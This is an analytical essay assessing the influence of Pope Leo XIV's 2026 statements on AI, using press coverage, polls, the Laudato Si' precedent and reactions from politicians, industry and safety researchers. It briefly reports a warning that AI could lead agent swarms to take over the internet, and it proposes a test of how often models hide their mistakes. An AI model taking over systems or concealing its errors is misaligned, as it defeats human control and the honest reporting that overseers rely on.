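Holy See officials don't treat conversation as a substitute for law. In October 2026 Czerny called stricter rules for AI indispensable, according to Kathpress' *Kardinal mahnt zu strengeren Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). He also found it remarkable that the heads of AI companies had themselves warned of the risks, and could think of hardly any precedent except perhaps some nuclear physicists.

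### What would show that a company had changed?

A company's praise for the Pope is very weak evidence that he influenced it. A policy that matches Church teaching is also very weak evidence, since the company may have had its own reasons for adopting it. Better evidence would be a record showing that Church representatives asked for something specific that the company had not been planning, and that the company then did it to its own disadvantage, for example by turning down a profitable contract or delaying a product until outsiders had tested it. Internal emails or minutes could help show why the company acted.

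Researchers could examine the Rome Call in a similar way because they know when each company signed. They could check whether Qualcomm or Salesforce became more open to outside testing after signing in 2025, and whether competitors that never signed changed just as much. If the competitors did, it would be hard to claim that signing mattered. If the signatories changed more, that would not prove the Rome Call was the cause, because companies probably sign when they already intend to improve.

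McGuire's suggestion about mercy would be the easiest to test. Anthropic could train two versions of a model, identical except that only one is trained on material about forgiveness, and count how often each hides its mistakes. If that version were more honest, McGuire, a priest, would have helped improve a commercial product. But customers want a model that admits its errors, so this would show only that Anthropic accepts useful advice. Accepting advice that lost it money would be a harder test, and one that matters more to Leo's argument.

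## Has the Pope's position changed anything?

Leo XIV's statements on AI have attracted a lot of attention, but there is little evidence that they have changed people's opinions of AI, and even less that a government or company has made a decision because of them. Press coverage does not show that readers were convinced, and a parliament may pass a law the Pope would like for reasons unrelated to him.

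### Coverage of the message and the encyclical

Mainly Catholic outlets reported the Geneva message of July 2026, including Kathpress, Catholic Culture, The Catholic Herald and The Good Newsroom. The encyclical had reached a much wider public in May. The New York Times (2026) compared it with the spirituality that Silicon Valley's AI enthusiasts were pursuing through technology. New Lines Magazine's *The Surprising Reach of Pope Leo’s New Doctrine on AI* (2026) appeared two days after the launch, and The Week's *AI* (2026) followed in June. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar* (2026), whose speakers included a specialist in nuclear security, took place on 30 July, three weeks after the Geneva message, but was about the encyclical.

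These are only examples of the coverage, but editors had clear reasons to give the encyclical more attention. It contained demands, and Leo launched it in person beside a founder of an AI company. The message contained no demands and had no such launch.

The secular press stayed interested into the autumn. Fortune covered Leo's August speech to Catholic legislators (Gioino (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*), and MercoPress (2026), a South American news agency, covered another speech a week later. Reuters' *Pope Leo calls for AI systems that don't foster divisions* (2026) even reported a September conference greeting about as mild as the Geneva message. By then, reporters were treating AI as a main theme of Leo's papacy, so a polite message about it was more newsworthy than it would have been a year earlier.

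Disagreement with President Trump helped too. Trump had called concerns about AI going rogue a "hoax". On 28 September a reporter on the papal plane asked Leo about catastrophic risks from AI, and he replied that he didn't think the experts' concerns were "fake news". The Associated Press put the disagreement in its headline, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’* (Winfield).

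On the same flight, Leo said people had been writing to the Vatican since May because they wanted to join a wider conversation about AI, according to Associated Press' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). That is a better sign that his position has had an effect than a headline is, since writing to the Vatican takes some effort.

### Polls on Leo and on AI

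The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,848 US Catholics from 26 May to 1 June 2026, starting the day after the encyclical came out. *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (Smith, 2026) reports that 78% had a favourable view of Leo, down from 84% the previous August. The fall was much steeper among Republicans.

| US Catholics | Favourable, August 2025 | Favourable, June 2026 | Unfavourable, August 2025 | Unfavourable, June 2026 |
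|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 84% | 72% | 6% | 22% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 89% | 84% | 2% | 5% |

Pew's report contains no question about AI, so the fall does not measure opinion of the encyclical. A more likely cause is the quarrel between Leo and Trump over the war in Iran, which became public in April. But the encyclical may have less influence among Catholic Republicans because more than a fifth of them already disliked Leo.

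In an Economist/YouGov survey from the same days, Trump trailed Leo by 54 points in net favourability, the share of people who like someone minus the share who don't (Scanlon 2026). Leo is clearly popular, but a parishioner can admire him and still think that strict AI rules would lead to American job losses.

Many Americans shared some of Leo's worries before he wrote the encyclical. The Weirton Daily Times' *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026) describes an Elon University survey of 1,005 American adults, released in September 2025. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good over ten years to core human capacities, including moral judgment and the sense of individual agency. The university also polled North Carolinians in April 2026 and found high support for limiting AI in schools. Both surveys predate the encyclical, so it can't have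 caused these results.

A March 2026 survey could serve as a baseline for measuring change since the encyclical. *What Catholics have told us about AI*, by ACS Technologies, which sells software to churches, reports on 1,500 respondents, 21% of them (about 315) Catholic. AI was not what they trusted least. If the company repeated the survey with the same number of Catholics, a shift of less than about eight points in their answers could be chance.

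### The climate encyclical of 2015

Researchers have much better evidence on *Laudato Si'*, the encyclical on the environment that Pope Francis released in June 2015. The results are mixed, in large part because of politics.

Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, interviewed 1,381 Americans by telephone in the week before the release of Francis's encyclical and 1,374 others afterwards. Knowing about the encyclical was associated with more concern about climate change among liberals and less among conservatives. Conservative Catholics, whose pope and political allies disagreed, tended to rate Francis as less credible on climate if they knew of the encyclical. The researchers concluded that his appeal had backfired with some conservatives. That conclusion is a little strong, because conservatives who follow the news closely were probably both more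 likely to have heard of the encyclical and more sceptical about climate change to begin with.

*The Francis Effect* (Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) is more encouraging for the Church. In this survey, 17% of Americans and 35% of American Catholics said Francis's position on global warming had influenced their own. Between spring and autumn, the share of Catholics who thought global warming was happening rose by 10 percentage points, compared with 4 among all Americans. But people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and Francis also visited the United States that September, so the researchers couldn't isolate the document's effect.

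Schuldt, Pearson and colleagues (2017) avoided these problems with an experiment, reported in *Brief exposure to Pope Francis heightens moral beliefs about climate change*. They showed a photograph of Francis to some of about 1,200 Americans, chosen at random, before asking them about climate change. Those who saw it were somewhat more likely to treat climate change as a moral issue, among both Republicans and Democrats. Because they were chosen at random, the photograph probably caused the difference. However, the researchers measured the effect within minutes, and it may have faded within hours.

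The studies are compatible if people respond differently to a pope than to a political argument about him. Seeing Francis's face may make conservatives think of their own faith, while hearing about the encyclical from a commentator who attacks it gives them a reason to oppose it.

Many Catholics never heard much about *Laudato Si'* from the Church. In *U.S. Catholic bishops' silence and denialism on climate change* (2021), Danielsen, DiLeo and Burke examined 12,077 columns that American bishops published in diocesan newspapers and similar outlets between 2014 and 2019. Only 93, or 0.8%, mentioned climate change. Few people will read a 42,000-word encyclical, so its effect on ordinary Catholics depends heavily on whether bishops and priests pass it on. The American bishops' guide to Leo's passages on war is an early sign that they may do more this time.

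### How far the comparison goes

In a September address, Leo himself asked for a "responsible and discerning approach" to both AI and the climate, Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo calls for ‘responsible and discerning approach’ to AI, climate change* reports. The two subjects differ in ways that could make his influence larger or smaller than Francis's.

American voters had already divided over climate change by 2015, but their opinions on AI were less settled in May 2026, so they should be easier to persuade. This advantage may not last. If Trump keeps calling fears about AI a hoax and Leo keeps contradicting him, some Republicans will form their view of AI the way they formed their view of climate change. Americans can also see Leo as a politician more easily than they could Francis, an Argentine, because Leo is the first American pope and was already in a public quarrel with the president.

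People also have more direct experience of AI. A woman whose insurer's software refuses her treatment already knows that something is wrong, though Leo may help her put it into words. Someone who finds a chatbot useful every day may be hard to persuade that anything is wrong.

Far fewer people also make the important decisions about AI than about climate change. Billions of drivers, farmers and power-station owners contribute to climate change, but a few companies build the most capable AI models. Leo could therefore have a large effect by persuading a dozen executives, even without changing public opinion, which is a reason to give polls less weight in judging him than in judging Francis.

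### Has anyone acted because of him?

A politician who quotes the Pope may have learned something from him or may only want support for an existing plan. Dates can rule out some claims of influence. Italy passed a national AI law in September 2025, eight months before the encyclical. On 16 September 2026, Cardinal Parolin spoke about AI at the Italian Parliament and asked for common rules made with "everyone's involvement". If Italy now adopts stricter rules, his speech might be part of the reason.

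*Laudato Si'* is also a reason for caution about crediting a pope with policy changes. Admirers of Francis like to connect the encyclical to the Paris climate agreement, which governments adopted six months after it came out. But China and the United States, the two largest emitters, had jointly announced their targets in November 2014, before the encyclical. When Trump visited the Vatican in May 2017, Francis gave him a copy. Eight days later, Trump announced that the United States would leave the agreement.

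Christopher Hale, an American commentator who strongly supports Leo, wrote in August that the AI encyclical had been "making a dent in Trump's Washington" since early June (Hale (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV to the World’s Governments*). He cited no law or vote there as evidence. He also argued that Silicon Valley can't bribe or frighten a pope, which is a good explanation of why people might trust Leo but doesn't show that anyone has obeyed him.

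Leo's appeal on autonomous weapons is the fairest test so far because he asked particular governments for a specific action. On 30 October he encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". They agreed to draft an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. It is hard to credit him with even this partial success, since most governments had backed a UN resolution on the subject the day before he spoke. The disappointing result does not prove that he had no influence, because any one government could block a stronger agreement.

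The Pope may also influence AI policy through legislators. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, Leo XIV (2026) told the International Catholic Legislators Network on 21 August that good laws should protect users from exploitation, preserve privacy and ensure transparency. About 200 members were present, according to MercoPress. They can introduce bills, so in a few years researchers could compare their votes on AI with those of similar colleagues who weren't in Rome. The address might not explain any difference, since politicians who travel to hear a pope probably agree with him more than most.

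AI companies, too, may have reached conclusions similar to Leo's for different reasons. Leo had called for slower AI development in the encyclical, and several large AI companies, including Anthropic, also did so in 2026, to give safety measures time to catch up. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet. An executive who believed that would want to slow down regardless of the encyclical.

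Influence is easier to check in court cases because courts give reasons for their decisions. Catholic scholars made moral arguments in a brief they filed for Anthropic in March 2026, but only the judge's written opinion could show whether those arguments affected the decision.

The Church's own institutions may be the first to change. In October 2017, forty Catholic institutions jointly announced that they would divest from fossil fuels, in a campaign that drew on *Laudato Si'*. Catholic hospitals treat about one in seven American hospital patients, and they buy a lot of software. If a hospital refused to buy a program because its maker wouldn't explain how it ranked patients, and the hospital's board minutes cited paragraph 105, that would be stronger evidence of Leo's influence than speeches praising him.

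### Objections from politicians

Members of the Trump administration responded differently to the encyclical. Vice President J.D. Vance, a Catholic who once worked in Silicon Valley, had read parts of it and said it sounded "very profound". Interior Secretary Doug Burgum dismissed its warnings as "editorializing". Vance's praise did not commit him to anything. Burgum's complaint is more interesting because it concerns what a pope is entitled to talk about.

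Catholic politicians have made the same complaint about other popes. Jeb Bush, a Catholic who was running for president in 2015, said of *Laudato Si'* that he didn't get economic policy from his bishops or his pope, and that religion should be about making people better. A Catholic critic of Leo could argue that the Church has authority on right and wrong but no special knowledge of software or arms control, so Catholics are free to reject his policies while accepting his principles.

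The objection is partly right. Whether a moratorium on autonomous weapons would work is a practical judgment, and an informed Catholic could think it would leave a country defenceless. But whether a machine may decide who dies is a moral question, and a pope who kept silent about it would be neglecting his job. Leo had already conceded part of the objection in May, when he told his audience that the Church had no technical answers.

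In a post on 14 September, Trump wrote of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres and accused China of benefiting from it. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns*. The strongest version of this argument is that a leader who can act at once is better placed than a committee to deal with a fast-moving technology, and that American rules could let China take the lead.

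But in the same post, Trump said his administration had stopped AI companies from doing bad things and had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over them. So he accepts that the companies need controlling and disagrees with Leo about who should do it. Leo wants institutions because a guardrail that consists of one man's judgment disappears when he leaves office. The argument about China remains serious, though, until China accepts the same limits.

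### Objections from the technology industry

The industry's responses ranged from Christopher Olah's request for outside critics to disagreement. The New York Times reported that Jeremy Nixon, an AI enthusiast, thought the Vatican launch showed how far apart the spiritual and technological worlds were. An enthusiast who expects machines to become a new kind of mind will not accept Leo's claim that AI is fundamentally unlike a person. Leo can reply, as he can to the functionalists, that people can decide who is responsible for a refused operation without settling that question.

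Before Leo became pope, the investor Marc Andreessen made the case against delay in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", since AI could prevent deaths from disease and accidents. That is true of a program that works, but hospitals have to test a program to find out whether it works, as the sepsis program showed.

### The support of AI safety researchers

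Researchers who fear that AI could escape human control have been among Leo's warmest supporters. On 30 October the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, brought a group of them to the Vatican. The physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the Vatican could help steer AI onto a better path with "strong moral leadership". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the leading developers were trying to build superhuman machines while admitting that success would carry "a good chance that every human being will die" (Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*).

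The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also attended, and called Leo "by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders" in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026). Such praise is poor evidence of influence, because these researchers had been warning about AI for years before the encyclical, and Tegmark's institute helped to organise the event at which he praised his hosts.

Many AI researchers think the danger Russell warns about is remote or exaggerated, and they could object that the Vatican is lending its authority to one side of a scientific dispute. Russell could answer that a danger that could kill everyone deserves precautions even if it is unlikely. Leo seems to be between them. He told reporters in September that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously.

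The alliance could still matter. Researchers can tell Leo which technical demands make sense, and he can reach a billion people who will never read a paper on AI safety. But others were also spreading the warning that autumn. A post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned on 9 September because he thought AI companies were gambling with people's lives, received more than 170 million views. If the public became more worried in those months, it would be very hard to tell how much of the change was due to the Pope.

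### What Leo said after July

Leo and his officials spoke about AI often in the months after the Geneva summit, on occasions ranging from a formal greeting to a press conference.

| Date in 2026 | Audience | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August | Catholic legislators | Laws should guide innovation, and poor countries risk becoming dependent on rich ones |
| 28 August | Experts in public administration | People are entrusting decisions about human life to machines |
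| 20 to 22 September | The AI4Peace conference in Rome | Technology should serve dignity and unite people |
| Late September | UNESCO | AI can't say what life means, and society judges people by efficiency |
| 28 September | Reporters on his plane | The experts' fears are not "fake news" |
| 30 October | AI scientists | Governments should move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons and build institutions to apply ethical principles |

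The address of 28 August comes closest to the phrase about human agency in the Geneva message. Leo was speaking to the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, whose members study and run public offices, so they are among the people who decide whether to automate a benefits system. He called it a serious problem that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines" (Leo XIV, 2026, *Audience with members of the "Institut International des Sciences Administratives"*). He gave no example, so he could have meant military targets, hospital treatment or both. He also complained that a few powerful companies hold these tools and that "the State struggles to regulate" them.

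He then went beyond the Geneva message by asking whether people would be able to control the machines. Parolin had written in July about people losing the power to decide, which can happen even with a simple scoring program that does exactly what its owner wants. Russell and Tegmark worry about a different danger, a machine that nobody can control. The encyclical had touched on unpredictable technology, but Leo gave the subject more weight from August on. In October he said that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences people can't foresee or control.

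The September message to AI4Peace was much more like the Geneva one. Father Andrea Ciucci, the chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, delivered the Pope's good wishes and his hope for a "renewed and widespread commitment" to the common good. Leo asked for technology "inspired by wisdom and charity" and promised his prayers. He was speaking far more bluntly elsewhere that month, which supports the view that the Geneva message was mild because of the occasion and not because he had retreated. At UNESCO he returned to his idea of dignity and warned against judging people by their efficiency (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pope Leo at UNESCO*).

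The 30 October address was the fullest statement of his position after the encyclical. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* lists its five points. Most of them repeat the encyclical, which Leo cited by paragraph throughout. He gave new prominence to a warning that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood could leave injured people facing "a faceless entity".

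Supporters of legal personhood could reply that a company is also an artificial person, and that its victims can sue it. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that Europe consider a special legal status for the most advanced robots, so that they could be liable for damage. But a company has money and directors. If a court held an AI agent that owned nothing responsible for wrongly emptying a bank account, the victim would get nothing unless the law also required insurance or made the developer pay. Leo's warning is a strong argument against any version of personhood that frees the developer from liability.

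Leo ended by calling for international institutions that can put agreed principles into practice. The Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reported this as the "most urgent" challenge, though the text Marcus reproduced says "perhaps the most urgent". Leo wanted these institutions to let people examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm.

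Pope Leo's basic position stayed the same between May and December, and the Holy See repeated its older demands in its November paper on autonomous weapons. His concerns widened to include losing control of the machines themselves. He also spoke more sharply, publicly contradicting a president's claim and telling governments what to do at a particular meeting. On institutions, he first said that rules are necessary and later that principles are no longer the main thing missing. But he did not propose a particular institution or say how one could make the United States or China comply.
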